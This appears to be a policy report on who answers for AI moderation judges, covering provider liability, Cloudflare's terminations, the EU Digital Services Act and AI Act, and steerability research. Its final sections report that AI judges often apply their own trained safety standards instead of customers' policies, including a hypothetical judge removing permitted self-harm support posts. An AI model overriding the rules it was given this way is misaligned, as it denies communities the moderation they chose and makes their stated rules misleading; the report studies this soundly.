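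A configurable judge could either carry out the customer's criteria or supply its own, depending on the policy. "Reject applicants without a current nursing licence" requires the model to do little more than read, while "Reject applicants who would not fit our culture" leaves it to decide almost everything. Judge Lin and Justice Barrett both drew this distinction about software, Lin when interpreting a discrimination statute and Barrett when considering free speech.

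In law, an agent normally acts under the control of whoever it works for, but Workday's customers can't inspect its decision rules. Chang argues that these employers still have enough control, because they can reconfigure the software, audit its results, override individual decisions or end the contract. A customer who writes the whole policy has more control than that, which could make it easier to treat the provider of a hosted judge as the customer's agent. But if the policy is very precise, it could be harder to show that the provider took part in the decision. A developer who only publishes weights, and performs no service for the employer, would probably be much harder to treat as an agent.

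In June 2026, Judge Lin largely denied another attempt by Workday to have the claims dismissed, as Fellows (2026) reports. The case is still going, and no court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. The agency theory depends on the wording of employment statutes, so it would not automatically help somebody who lost a social media account.

### What a provider can foresee

Providers often know little about what a given customer is doing. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see along its supply chain. A company generally knows the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those businesses deal with, but not much beyond. Cobbe and colleagues also note that AI services typically make few or no checks on customers' identities or intentions. A provider of open weights may not even know who its customers are.

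Customers know what they are using the judge for, but not how the provider trained it. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), companies probably keep such knowledge to themselves mostly for commercial confidentiality, and some risks appear only when one company's technology interacts with another's. The paper proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm.

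By those criteria, a provider has little responsibility for a misuse that it could neither see nor stop. But it can often predict the kind of misuse without knowing who will commit it. Anyone releasing a judge that works for chess forums can predict that some employer will use it on staff messages, because the software needs no changes to do that. Zentropi lists deactivating user accounts as a suitable use of its model, so it should expect that a false verdict could lead to someone losing their account.

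Foreseeing that some customers will cause harm cannot by itself make a provider liable, since knife makers also know that a few of their customers will stab people. But a provider with this general foresight has reason to test for likely harms before release and to warn customers about them. The case for cutting off a particular customer is much stronger once the provider learns what that customer is doing. Providers ban some uses in their terms, but a ban has little effect if nobody can detect violations.

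### Faults that every customer shares

Imagine an AI judge that classifies ordinary Nigerian Pidgin as aggressive. A dating app, a game and a local news site all use it, and each gets a few complaints a month from users who insist they were being friendly. Each might well blame bad luck or a badly worded policy. Someone who could see all three sets of complaints would notice the pattern quickly.

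Cobbe and colleagues point to facial recognition, where a service that performs poorly on some demographic groups passes that weakness to every application built on it. Customers may not notice the problem until something odd happens, and they may then struggle to trace its source. The provider can do both more easily because it can test the model directly, and one correction to a hosted judge reaches every customer.

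Judge Lin relied on a similar point when she allowed applicants over forty to bring age claims against Workday collectively. In her May 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, she wrote that whether the system disadvantaged older applicants "cuts across the proposed collective", however much weight particular employers gave its recommendations. Chang reports that Workday disclosed about 1.1 billion processed applications for the period. If the allegation is right, suing employers one at a time would be a slow way to correct a single fault in Workday's system.

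People other than the provider can sometimes find and fix a judge's faults. Outsiders can test open-weight judges, sometimes better than the provider, because they speak languages its staff don't. A customer that fine-tunes its own copy can repair a fault, but only for itself. The provider of an open-weight judge can correct a fault only for customers who install the new version.

Providers might also answer that all statistical models make mistakes. Nissenbaum complained in 1996 that programmers excused errors by calling bugs inevitable, and Cooper and colleagues find that machine learning makes the excuse more plausible. They imagine a skin cancer detector that is 94 per cent accurate in testing. If it performs as promised, its developers can describe every wrong diagnosis as one of the errors they expected. That is a fair reply about a single unlucky patient, but not if most of the errors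 fell on patients with dark skin, because the developers could have looked for that and done something about it.

Shared faults seem to be the best reason for keeping the provider answerable, and they mainly support a duty to repair. Unlike the argument from vague wording, this one does not weaken when the customer writes a better policy, because the judge could still misread Pidgin even if the platform defined every term carefully.

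### The neutral-tool defence

Nobody expects the maker of a word processor to answer for a libellous letter, or a database company to answer for every blacklist its customers store. Both products contribute to the harm, and both companies know that such things happen. We leave them alone partly because making them answer for every document would force them to read every document, which would be awful.

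A provider that had to answer for its customers' policies would want to approve them. It would start by rejecting plainly vicious policies, but its lawyers would soon worry about merely risky ones. A health forum for drug users and a support group for sex workers both have to allow conversations that most sites ban. A cautious provider could refuse both, and its legal department would then be setting limits for thousands of communities that never chose it. Advocates of customer-written rules were trying to avoid that kind of central control.

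Cloudflare has long made this argument about a different technology. It protects websites from cyberattacks, and by 2022 more than 20 per cent of the web used its security services. That year its chief executive, Matthew Prince, and its head of public policy, Alissa Starzak, wrote in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* that a telephone company doesn't cut off people who say racist things on the phone, and a fire department doesn't check a homeowner's moral character before putting out a fire. They also argued that the organisations closest to content can best judge whether it is abusive.

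By then Cloudflare had already made two exceptions, and it was about to make a third.

### Cloudflare's three exceptions

The first was the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site that Cloudflare dropped in August 2017. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Prince wrote that the tipping point came when the people behind the site claimed that Cloudflare secretly supported their ideology. In a blunter email to staff, quoted in ITPro's *Cloudflare terminates service to Daily Stormer*, he wrote that he "woke up in a bad mood" and decided to kick the site off the internet. He called the decision arbitrary and thought nobody should have that power.

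In his public post, Prince gave serious reasons against what he had just done. Hackers had asked Cloudflare to get out of the way so that they could attack the site, and he did not want vigilantes deciding what stayed online. He thought due process required that people can know the rules in advance, and that courts and legislators had a legitimacy that companies lacked. He also expected that Cloudflare would find it harder to refuse the next government that wanted a site taken down. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly warned that any tactic used against neo-Nazis "will soon be used against others" (quoted in Fortune, 2017).

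The second was 8chan, a forum that Cloudflare dropped in 2019 after a mass shooting in El Paso, Texas. The suspected gunman appeared to have posted a screed there just before the attack. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince drew the line at platforms that had directly inspired tragic events and were "lawless by design". He also explained why Cloudflare usually stays out of such decisions, and his reason applies closely to AI judges. Many of Cloudflare's customers run platforms of their own, and rules stricter than theirs would undercut their ability to set their own policies. Prince doubted that dropping 8chan would achieve much, because the Daily Stormer had soon come back with a competitor's help and its operators boasted of having more readers than ever.

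In 2022, Prince and Starzak concluded that Cloudflare should not hold this power. They reported that after both terminations, many more authoritarian governments had tried to get the company to drop human rights organisations, often quoting its own justifications back to it.

Three days later Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a site known for stalking and harassment. According to Fortune (2022), the transgender streamer Clara Sorrenti had started a campaign to make the company act. Cloudflare denied giving in to pressure. In *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022), it described an immediate threat to human life that was growing faster than the police could respond. It added that it should have waited for legal process in the two earlier cases, and that its policy had not changed. It wanted a way for companies to work quickly with the authorities in an emergency, but none existed, so it acted alone.

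The dangers Prince described seem to have been real, since foreign governments did use the precedents. But the company, which had argued carefully for neutrality and had just repeated the argument in public, still faced a case in which it was unwilling to stay neutral. A provider that promises never to look at what its customers do may well end up improvising too, so it would do better to decide in advance what counts as an emergency.

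But Cloudflare's defence fits AI judges only in part. Its security service works in much the same way whatever a site publishes, whereas an AI judge reads the post and returns a verdict on it, which a telephone company does not do. Cloudflare itself accepts more responsibility when it is closer to the content. Its policy allows it to remove material it hosts if it considers that material harmful, but it would not apply the same policy to its security customers.

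A better test of whether a tool is neutral is to imagine swapping it for a competitor's. A company that moves its blacklist to another database keeps the same names, but if it moves its policy to another judge, some verdicts will probably change. Cobbe and colleagues draw a similar distinction between the parts of a supply chain that determine its outcomes and those that could be swapped without affecting them. Word processors can be swapped in this way, but judges mostly can't, unless the policy is so precise that any competent model would give the same answer.

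Withdrawal also has different consequences. A site that loses its protection may go offline under attack, while a platform that loses its judge can hire moderators or use another model. If the judge runs on open weights, the provider can't withdraw it.

The fear of censorship is still a good argument against making providers approve customers' policies, but it supports less than the defence suggests. Providers can test whether their judge misreads Pidgin without seeing any customer's rules, so the fear of censorship is no reason not to require that test.

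### What the contracts do

Providers try to use their terms of service to settle who is answerable. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of AI providers' terms, found recurring clauses that offer no warranties, cap what the provider will pay, and require users to indemnify the provider, meaning to cover its losses if somebody else makes a claim. OpenAI's terms state that users own the output and "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness".

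That last duty is odd when the output is a verdict. A customer could check a sample of verdicts, or every verdict that leads to a suspension, but evaluating all of them would mean doing the moderation twice.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) criticises generative AI companies' consumer terms, arguing that they make only the user responsible when something goes wrong, whatever data the company trained the model on and however it set up the service. Business customers, especially large ones, may get better terms. But according to Cobbe and colleagues, smaller ones usually have to accept a standard contract in which the provider can change or withdraw the service at will and disclaims responsibility for what happens through it. Nissenbaum described a similar practice among software companies in the 1990s as "ownership without liability".

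Providers have decent reasons for some of these clauses. A provider that charges a fraction of a cent per verdict can't insure every customer against every lawsuit, and a customer who writes a discriminatory policy should bear the cost of it. A contract could reasonably make the customer pay for bad rules and the provider pay for faults in the model, but a blanket disclaimer excludes the provider's liability for both.

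Courts do not always accept the parties' own description of their relationship. Chang notes that a vendor called an "independent contractor" can still be an agent if the facts show that it is one. Under European data protection law, the company that decides how and why personal data is used is the "controller" and has most of the duties, while a company that only follows its instructions is a "processor". AI providers usually claim to be processors. Cobbe and colleagues point out that the EU's highest court looks at who actually has influence, whatever the contract calls them. However, this scrutiny only helps if someone brings a case.

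Model contracts could spare small customers from negotiating alone. The AI Act encourages the EU's AI Office to recommend voluntary terms for companies that supply components of high-risk systems, but *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reported in November that the terms had still not appeared. A public procurement group has drafted its own model clauses with support from the European Commission. But even an excellent contract would do little for the person judged, who usually can't enforce it.

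### What sharing responsibility would require

Most of a provider's duties would concern the judge itself and wouldn't require inspecting customers' policies. The provider would start by documenting the judge's limits, including the kinds of policy it was tested on, where it failed, and how it tends to read common words that customers leave undefined. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* argues that suppliers should state clearly whether their model is suitable for a high-risk use, and under what conditions. Doing this also protects providers, because a customer who ignores a clear warning has a much weaker complaint. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a creator who hasn't properly specified a model's intended use could bear some of the blame for a resulting harm.

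Providers would also publish error rates by language, measured on the job the judge actually does. For gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI published scores on a general-knowledge exam, which don't much help a platform decide whether to suspend people. Precision and recall should appear separately, because low precision in Yoruba means the judge flags innocent posts by Yoruba speakers, while low recall leaves them exposed to abuse it would have caught in English. Testing costs money, and a rule requiring it in a hundred languages might leave only the largest companies in the market. A small provider could at least list the languages it hasn't tested, which costs almost nothing.

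Providers of hosted judges need to number their versions, give notice of changes, and keep the old version available for a while alongside the new one. Customers could then rerun a few hundred past cases and see which verdicts change before any users are affected. Perspective's customers couldn't do this when Jigsaw retrained the model without telling them. Providers would have to give up some of the freedom their contracts now reserve and pay to run two versions at once.

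Appeals are harder because the provider shouldn't decide them. It doesn't know the community, and it would become the censor that proponents of the neutral-tool defence warn about. It can keep the relevant version available so that the platform can rerun a disputed verdict. It can also collect reports of verdicts that platforms reversed, which is how somebody would notice the trouble with Pidgin. But those reports may contain private messages, and some customers run the judge on their own machines so that no other company sees them. Reporting only the number of reversals by language and type of rule would reveal much less, but would make it harder to work out what went wrong.

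The platform would have to tell users which model judged them. That information is often hard to find. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) observes that researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations supply which others in AI. A suspended fan who doesn't know the provider's name can't ask it anything, and the provider has little commercial reason to make itself easier to find, because the fan doesn't pay for the judge.

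## The case for public law, and what the EU Digital Services Act requires

Some people think that neither the platform nor the provider of its AI judge should have the final say over limits on speech. They think such limits need a public basis, a legitimate aim, penalties in proportion to the harm, and a remedy for mistakes, regardless of who wrote the policy or trained the model.

### Human-rights standards for moderation

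These requirements come from the law on what governments may do. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict expression only through law, only for certain aims, such as protecting public order or other people's rights, and only as far as necessary. The Covenant also entitles people to a remedy when a state violates their rights. An AI judge could follow its policy perfectly and still fail the Article 19 test. If a ministry had its judge remove all criticism of the minister, the rule would have no legitimate aim, and a more accurate judge would remove more of the criticism.

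The Covenant binds states, not companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are not legally binding, but they give companies their own responsibility to respect human rights. A company should avoid causing or contributing to harm, and it should also try to prevent harm that its products are directly linked to through a business relationship, even if it did not contribute to that harm. So the provider of an AI judge has some responsibility under the Principles even when the customer wrote every objectionable rule.

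David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, applied these ideas to online platforms. Kaye (2018) recommended that companies apply human rights standards at all stages of their operations and be far more transparent, "from rule-making to enforcement of the rules". He called the companies "enigmatic regulators" and said their "platform law" lacked clarity, consistency, accountability and remedy (reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Report of the Special Rapporteur*). He drew on the Guiding Principles (Ranking Digital Rights, *UN Human Rights Council report on platform content regulation*, 2018). He also recommended that automated moderation be "rigorously audited", which WITNESS welcomed in *New United Nations report calls on companies to take a human rights* (2018).

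But rules made for governments don't fit private forums very well. A chess forum can ban all talk of politics, and its members can discuss it elsewhere, but a government that banned political talk across a whole country would violate the Covenant. Workable rules for platforms therefore have to leave them fairly free to choose their topics, while being stricter about whether users can find out the rules, whether penalties are proportionate, and whether anyone hears appeals. The EU has taken roughly this approach.

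### What the Act requires of platforms

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has applied in full since February 2024. It covers "intermediary services", which carry or store information for other people, and it puts more duties on some kinds than on others. The Act calls the company that runs the service the "provider", whereas this report calls it the customer of the company that supplies the AI judge.

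Article 14 of the adopted text, which the Council of the European Union published, requires every intermediary service to explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, what it restricts. The explanation must cover its moderation policies and tools, and the roles of algorithms and human review. The service must enforce its restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for users' fundamental rights. The chess forum can keep its ban on politics, but closing someone's account over a single remark about an election might be disproportionate.

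Article 14 is less clear on whether a platform has to publish the exact policy it gives to its judge. It requires "information on" policies, and a platform could argue that a summary is enough. Users might then see one line about harassment while the judge applies ten pages, much as members of r/unpopularopinion could read the rules but not the AutoModerator settings. Platforms must also tell users about significant changes to their terms, but a new version of the judge can change many verdicts even if the terms stay the same.

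Article 15 requires a public report on moderation at least once a year. If a platform uses automated tools, the report must describe them, state their purposes and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". It must also give the number of complaints and the number of decisions the platform reversed.

Reversals after complaints do not show how often the judge was wrong, because most people never complain. If a platform removes 10,000 posts, 400 users complain and it restores 100 of the posts, it has reversed a quarter of the contested decisions and 1 per cent of all removals, but neither figure is the judge's error rate. To estimate the judge's precision, staff would have to check a random sample of removals. If 60 out of 500 were mistakes, precision would be 88 per cent. To estimate recall, they would also need to check a sample of posts that stayed up. The platform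 can run these checks without the provider's help, and it has to, because the provider's test scores come from other policies and other people's posts.

Article 17 requires a hosting service to give a "statement of reasons" to anyone whose post or account it restricts. Restrictions include removing or demoting a post, suspending an account, and stopping payments. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule or law the service relied on, why the content falls under that rule or law, and how to contest the decision. It must also disclose any use of automation, including whether software found the post. The service must provide the statement no later than it imposes the restriction. It doesn't have to provide one for deceptive bulk advertising or to users whose electronic contact details it doesn't have.

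Online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread their users' content to the public, must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The original removal can still be fully automatic. The Act doesn't define how closely staff must supervise. An employee who approves an AI judge's recommendation every twenty seconds is arguably supervising, even if users wouldn't consider that a real appeal.

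Under Article 21, a user who loses the complaint can go to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The procedure costs the user little or nothing. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 for very complex disputes. If it sides with the user, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The body's decisions are not binding, and the user can go to court at any stage.

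The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have further duties. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks their services create every year, including risks to freedom of expression and risks from their own moderation systems. They must also do this before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, which could well include a new AI judge. The assessment must account for linguistic differences, so a platform should check whether its judge works worse in Maltese than in German. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, and Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit at the platform's expense. A platform can reject an auditor's recommendations, but it must justify doing so and describe any alternative measures it has taken.

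Small firms (those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or on their balance sheet) don't have to publish the yearly reports, run a complaint system or deal with the dispute bodies, unless they have a very large number of users. They still have to follow Article 14, give reasons, and offer users a way to contact them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 6 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

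### A warning about mushrooms

Imagine that Ana belongs to a hiking forum in Portugal. The company that runs the forum has 70 staff and uses another company's hosted AI judge. Ana writes: "Don't pick the pale ones under the oaks. They're death caps, and half of one can kill you." The forum's policy bans instructions for poisoning people. The judge gives her post a score of 0.82, which is above the forum's threshold of 0.7, so the forum's software removes it.

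The forum owes Ana everything in this table. The Act gives her no claim against the judge's provider.

| What the forum owes Ana | Can it manage without the judge's provider? |
|---|---|
| Reasons for the removal, including the rule and the use of automation | Mostly. It knows the rule and the score, but not why the model took a warning for instructions |
| A free complaint, decided under the supervision of qualified staff | Yes. Someone can read the post and restore it |
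| Cooperation with a certified dispute body | Yes, though it may struggle to answer technical questions about the judge |
| Diligent and proportionate enforcement of its rules | Only in part. It can change the policy or the threshold, but not the model |
| Compensation if it breaches the Act and she suffers a loss | Yes |

The statement of reasons has to explain why the forum considers the post to break the rule, and the forum can do that without knowing what happened inside the model. It could write that the post identifies a deadly mushroom and gives the lethal amount. That would be a bad reason, but it is clear enough for Ana to contest. The statement wouldn't tell her what caused the verdict. Lawyers often justify decisions without giving the causes, so that omission may be acceptable for a single post.

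In practice, though, the forum won't have a person write each statement. It must give its reasons by the time the post disappears, so it will probably use a stock sentence for each rule or have a language model write the statement. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on decision records, describes the statement of reasons as "the most developed existing instance of a per-decision record with prescribed content". Yet a forum could fill in every required item about Ana's post and still leave a record that nobody could use to find the fault.

 

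If Ana complains, the person who reads her post will presumably restore it, but she is unlikely to get any money. Article 54 gives users a right to seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Act, and an honest mistake that the forum corrects promptly may not be a breach.

The harder problem is keeping the judge from removing the next member's warning, perhaps about hemlock. The forum can add an exception for safety advice, and that may work. If it doesn't, the forum needs to know whether a recent update caused the error and whether the judge handles Portuguese worse than English. Only the provider is likely to know. A forum that keeps using a judge it knows to be removing safety warnings may eventually fail its own duty of diligence under Article 14. It therefore has a reason to press the provider for answers, though whether it gets them depends on its contract.

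Ana would have fewer rights if the forum had 12 staff. It would still have to give her reasons, but it would not have to offer a complaint procedure or a dispute body. She might also have fewer rights in a newspaper's comments section, which the Act's preamble gives as an example of a minor feature that may not count as an online platform.

### Why the judge's provider is usually outside the Act

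The Act applies only to intermediary services, which it defines as transmitting, caching or hosting information. A company that receives a post, scores it and returns the score is doing something else. It might keep the post in a log for a while, and someone could argue that this is hosting, but the customer isn't paying for storage. A provider that only publishes weights never receives the post. Even the definition of content moderation in Article 3 covers only activities "undertaken by providers of intermediary services", which here means the forum.

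Regulators can still question the judge's provider. Article 51 lets national regulators demand information from any business that may reasonably know about a suspected infringement, inspect its premises and ask its staff for explanations. The European Commission has similar powers when it investigates very large platforms, and can ask for an explanation of algorithms during an inspection. A company that gives misleading answers or refuses an inspection risks a fine of up to 1 per cent of its turnover. But these powers depend on somebody suspecting a platform of breaking the Act. They don't oblige a provider to test its judge in Portuguese, announce updates or fix anything, and Ana can't use them.

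Data protection law may reach further. EU law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In December 2023 the EU's highest court considered how this applied to SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that the lenders made the decisions, but the court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same could be true of an AI judge's score when a platform uses it to close accounts automatically. But SCHUFA decided how to score people, while an AI judge applies a policy that the customer wrote, and losing one post about mushrooms is probably not significant enough. The ruling makes it harder for a provider to argue that it only supplies numbers, but it doesn't establish that moderation providers are making decisions.

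### What the AI Act and product liability add

The EU's AI Act does bind the companies that build AI systems. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, monitoring workers' behaviour and deciding who gets public benefits, but not ordinary content moderation. So the AI Act covers some of the people the Digital Services Act protects least, such as an employee whose boss runs staff messages through an AI judge.

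The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, examine its data for bias, document the system and tell deployers how accurate it is. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep its logs. As *Record Sufficiency* notes, Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

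But a customer can become the provider. If an employer uses a general-purpose model to monitor staff, and the model wasn't sold for a high-risk use, the AI Act treats the employer as the provider of the resulting system. This is fair in one respect, because the employer chose the use, but it makes a company that may have no machine-learning staff responsible for documenting a model it didn't train.

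These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

Separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do, which would help the hiking forum. But most open-weight models under free licences are exempt from that requirement, and a small judge that only returns scores may not count as general-purpose.

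The new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for damage from defects without proof of fault. It only partly addresses the problem of many hands, because it covers only certain kinds of damage: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. A removed post or a few weeks without an account will rarely qualify. Someone who lost ten years of family photographs along with their account might have a better claim, if a court accepted that the AI judge was defective and had caused the loss.

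### How enforcement stood in late 2026

The Commission supervises the very large platforms, and national regulators supervise most others. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted commitments from Meta on how people report illegal content and challenge decisions on Facebook and Instagram. A year earlier, it had preliminarily found that users could not explain their appeals or attach evidence. Meta will now provide a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). People will also reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of 11 to 20. The commitments are legally binding and Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

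It took a legal proceeding to get Meta to add a text box to its appeals form, and the box helps only if somebody reads what users write in it. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that wrongful account bans remain a large problem and that Meta apparently also automates some of its complaint handling. The campaign group Repro Uncensored had documented more than 700 reports across Europe during the year, over 360 of them in EU countries. Its founder wants Meta to explain who examines the new evidence and what part automation plays. In early December, the Commission had no open case on Meta's moderation or complaint procedures, though it can open new ones.

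Other cases have concentrated on risk assessments. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million over an assessment that relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining Temu's own service, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an overview from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. A very large platform would make much the same mistake if it defended its AI judge by citing the provider's benchmark scores.

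On 3 December the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the risk stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta can still reply before any final decision. None of these cases was about a judge the platform had bought from another company, so they don't show how the Commission would treat a platform that blamed its supplier.

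### What the data shows about automation

Online platforms other than small ones must send their statements of reasons to the public DSA Transparency Database. It has separate fields for whether software detected the content and whether the decision was automatic, as *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) describes. Neither field identifies the model or the company that supplied it. If one provider's update caused wrongful removals on twenty platforms, a researcher couldn't find the connection from those fields.

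Some of the entries are also hard to believe. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reviews studies that found Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded no fully automated actions in the database. X also mentioned some automation in its reports but recorded none in the database. The companies may have understood the categories differently, and the form may not suit how they work. Either way, nobody can use these entries to calculate what share of decisions software makes.

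The reasons platforms give tend to lack detail. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) reports that most of the reasons they submit cite only a violation of their terms. Platforms must choose a category from a list of seventeen, but the more specific fields are optional. Article 17 requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but there is no benchmark for this, so platforms largely decide how much to say.

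AI judges could improve this with little extra work. A platform that already gives its judge a detailed policy could record which clause the post broke and include it in the statement. This would work even with fast judges that write no reasoning, as long as the platform asks about each clause separately. The platform could also record the model's name and version. The Act doesn't clearly require platforms to record the clause or the model details.

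### Objections to the public-law approach

Critics worry that legal duties encourage platforms to remove too much. Under Article 6, a host is protected from liability for a user's illegal content only if it doesn't know about the content or acts quickly once it does. A platform can therefore face liability for leaving up an illegal post, but it usually loses very little by removing a lawful one.

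AI judges may add to this pressure. According to the Act's preamble, a host can gain knowledge of illegal content through its own investigations. Article 7 protects hosts from losing their exemption merely because they search for illegal content in good faith, but it doesn't settle whether a host has this knowledge when a judge flags a post as probably illegal and no human looks at the flag. A cautious lawyer would advise removing everything the judge flags.

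The usual reply is that the Act also discourages wrongful removals, because platforms have to give reasons, hear complaints and sometimes pay a dispute body's fees. Platforms must also suspend people who keep sending plainly unfounded reports, and no authority may impose a general duty to monitor what users post. This reply is decent for large platforms but much weaker for small ones, which face the same liability for illegal content without having to hear complaints. Their users are the most exposed to over-removal and have the fewest ways to challenge it.

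The exemptions for small firms respond to another objection, that these firms can't afford to comply. The Act also gives a growing company 12 months after it stops being small before the duties for online platforms apply. Writing reasons for every removal still takes work, though an automated judge that identifies the broken rule can do much of it. The exemptions seem reasonable for a forum run by five people, but they are harder to defend for a small company whose automated judge makes thousands of decisions a day, since AI lets a firm with few staff moderate many people.

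The most serious objection is that governments that want censorship can copy the Act's legal form. The Act defines "illegal content" as whatever breaks EU law or the law of a member state, so its effect on speech depends heavily on what those laws prohibit. Article 36 also lets the Commission require very large platforms to act against serious threats to public security or public health.

Defenders can point to the limits on these powers. National laws count only if they comply with EU law. National regulators must act independently, and an order to remove content must state its legal basis, explain why the content is illegal and tell the platform and the user how to challenge it. Crisis measures can last three months at a time, must be strictly necessary, and leave the platform to choose the specific steps. Kaye's standards are also meant to help, because he hoped human rights law would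 let companies "counter authoritarian demands".

These limits depend on courts and regulators that a government can't simply overrule. In a country without such courts and regulators, the government could copy the fines, removal orders and complaint forms, and users could still lose their accounts for criticising the president, even if they received a clear and specific statement of reasons.

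## Whether the judge follows the customer's rules or its own

The Digital Services Act makes platforms explain their rules and say which rule each removal was based on, but this helps users only if the software applies those rules. Suppose a support forum for people who self-harm lets its members discuss self-harm, but its AI judge flags their posts for removal anyway because its training makes it treat the subject as dangerous. The forum's published rules would be misleading, and its statements of reasons would cite rules that had little to do with the removals.

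The argument for leaving the rules to customers has the same weakness. If the judge imposes standards of its own, the customer has set only some of the rules, and the provider has set the rest for every customer. The customer is responsible for nearly all of the rules, including those nobody should have written, if the judge applies whatever policy it receives.

### Measuring steerability

One way to find out is to keep the posts the same, change the policy, and count how many verdicts change. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, define a judge's steerability as that share:

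steerability = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[*f*(*xᵢ* | *s′*) ≠ *f*(*xᵢ* | *s*)]

*N* is the number of posts, *xᵢ* is one of them, *s* is the old policy and *s′* is the new one. *f*(*xᵢ* | *s*) is the judge's verdict on the post under the old policy. The square bracket equals 1 if the verdicts under the two policies differ and 0 if they match. If 50 of 1,000 verdicts change, steerability is 5 per cent.

A high steerability figure isn't necessarily good, because the formula doesn't measure whether the right verdicts changed. Suppose a new policy should change the verdicts on 15 posts out of 100, and two judges were both perfect under the old policy. The first changes 5 verdicts, all correctly, and so makes 10 errors under the new policy. The second changes 15, but only 5 of them correctly, so it makes 20 errors. The second judge's steerability is three times as high even though it makes twice as many errors.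 A useful test therefore also needs people to work out the correct verdict under each policy.

When a judge changes too few verdicts, the usually suspected cause is its prior, the learned tendency to call something safe or unsafe regardless of the policy.

### Thirteen judges and two altered policies

Alloula and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Cohere, tested 13 models. Their main dataset had 779 requests to chatbots in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The starting policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate, and it generally allowed neutral information about these subjects.

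They then altered it in two ways. One version classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classed any mention of any of the five subjects as unsafe, so even asking where to find help with self-harm would break the policy. Human annotators had already recorded the subject and severity of each request, so the researchers knew the correct answer under every version.

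On average, the judges changed about 5 per cent of their verdicts but should have changed over 15 per cent. Even if every change was correct, they made only about a third of the changes needed. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

The researchers also removed the policy altogether. Accuracy, measured against the starting policy, stayed about the same or rose slightly. The judges had evidently learned something close to that policy in training and didn't need the text. A company with fairly conventional rules could therefore test a judge, get good results, and never discover that the judge would have returned much the same verdicts without them.

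Most of the judges could follow a strange rule when it didn't conflict with anything they had learned about safety. To check whether the models were simply bad at following instructions, the researchers gave them a policy under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most scored above 95 per cent on a set of texts about sports and other harmless topics.

Another experiment kept the subjects and conditions of the policies but dropped all mention of safety. The judges had to answer "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". Steerability more than doubled, though it still fell short of what the altered policies required. Alloula and colleagues attribute the increase to safety training, which they say attaches firm expectations to the words "safe" and "unsafe" but not to "1" and "2".

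A customer could copy this trick but would need to check the results. When the judges assessed chatbots' replies in the same four languages under the stricter policy, switching to numbers cut their balanced accuracy from 68.4 to 49.4 per cent. Balanced accuracy gives safe and unsafe items equal weight, so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

The judges used new facts more readily than they followed new standards. Short explanations of slang and events from after July 2024 raised their F1 scores by 0.06 on average. Explanations of regional terms, most of which the models had probably already learned in training, did not consistently help. So a football site can probably teach a judge what a new insult means, though it may have more trouble getting the judge to treat the insult as acceptable.

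### Which judges were in the test

Only one of the 13 models, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, was built to apply a customer's policy. It is the smaller of OpenAI's two released models. Ten were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The other two, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, are safety classifiers trained on set categories of harm. CoPE, Shieldstral and PolicyLM were not included. The 5 per cent average therefore mostly reflects general-purpose models used as judges.

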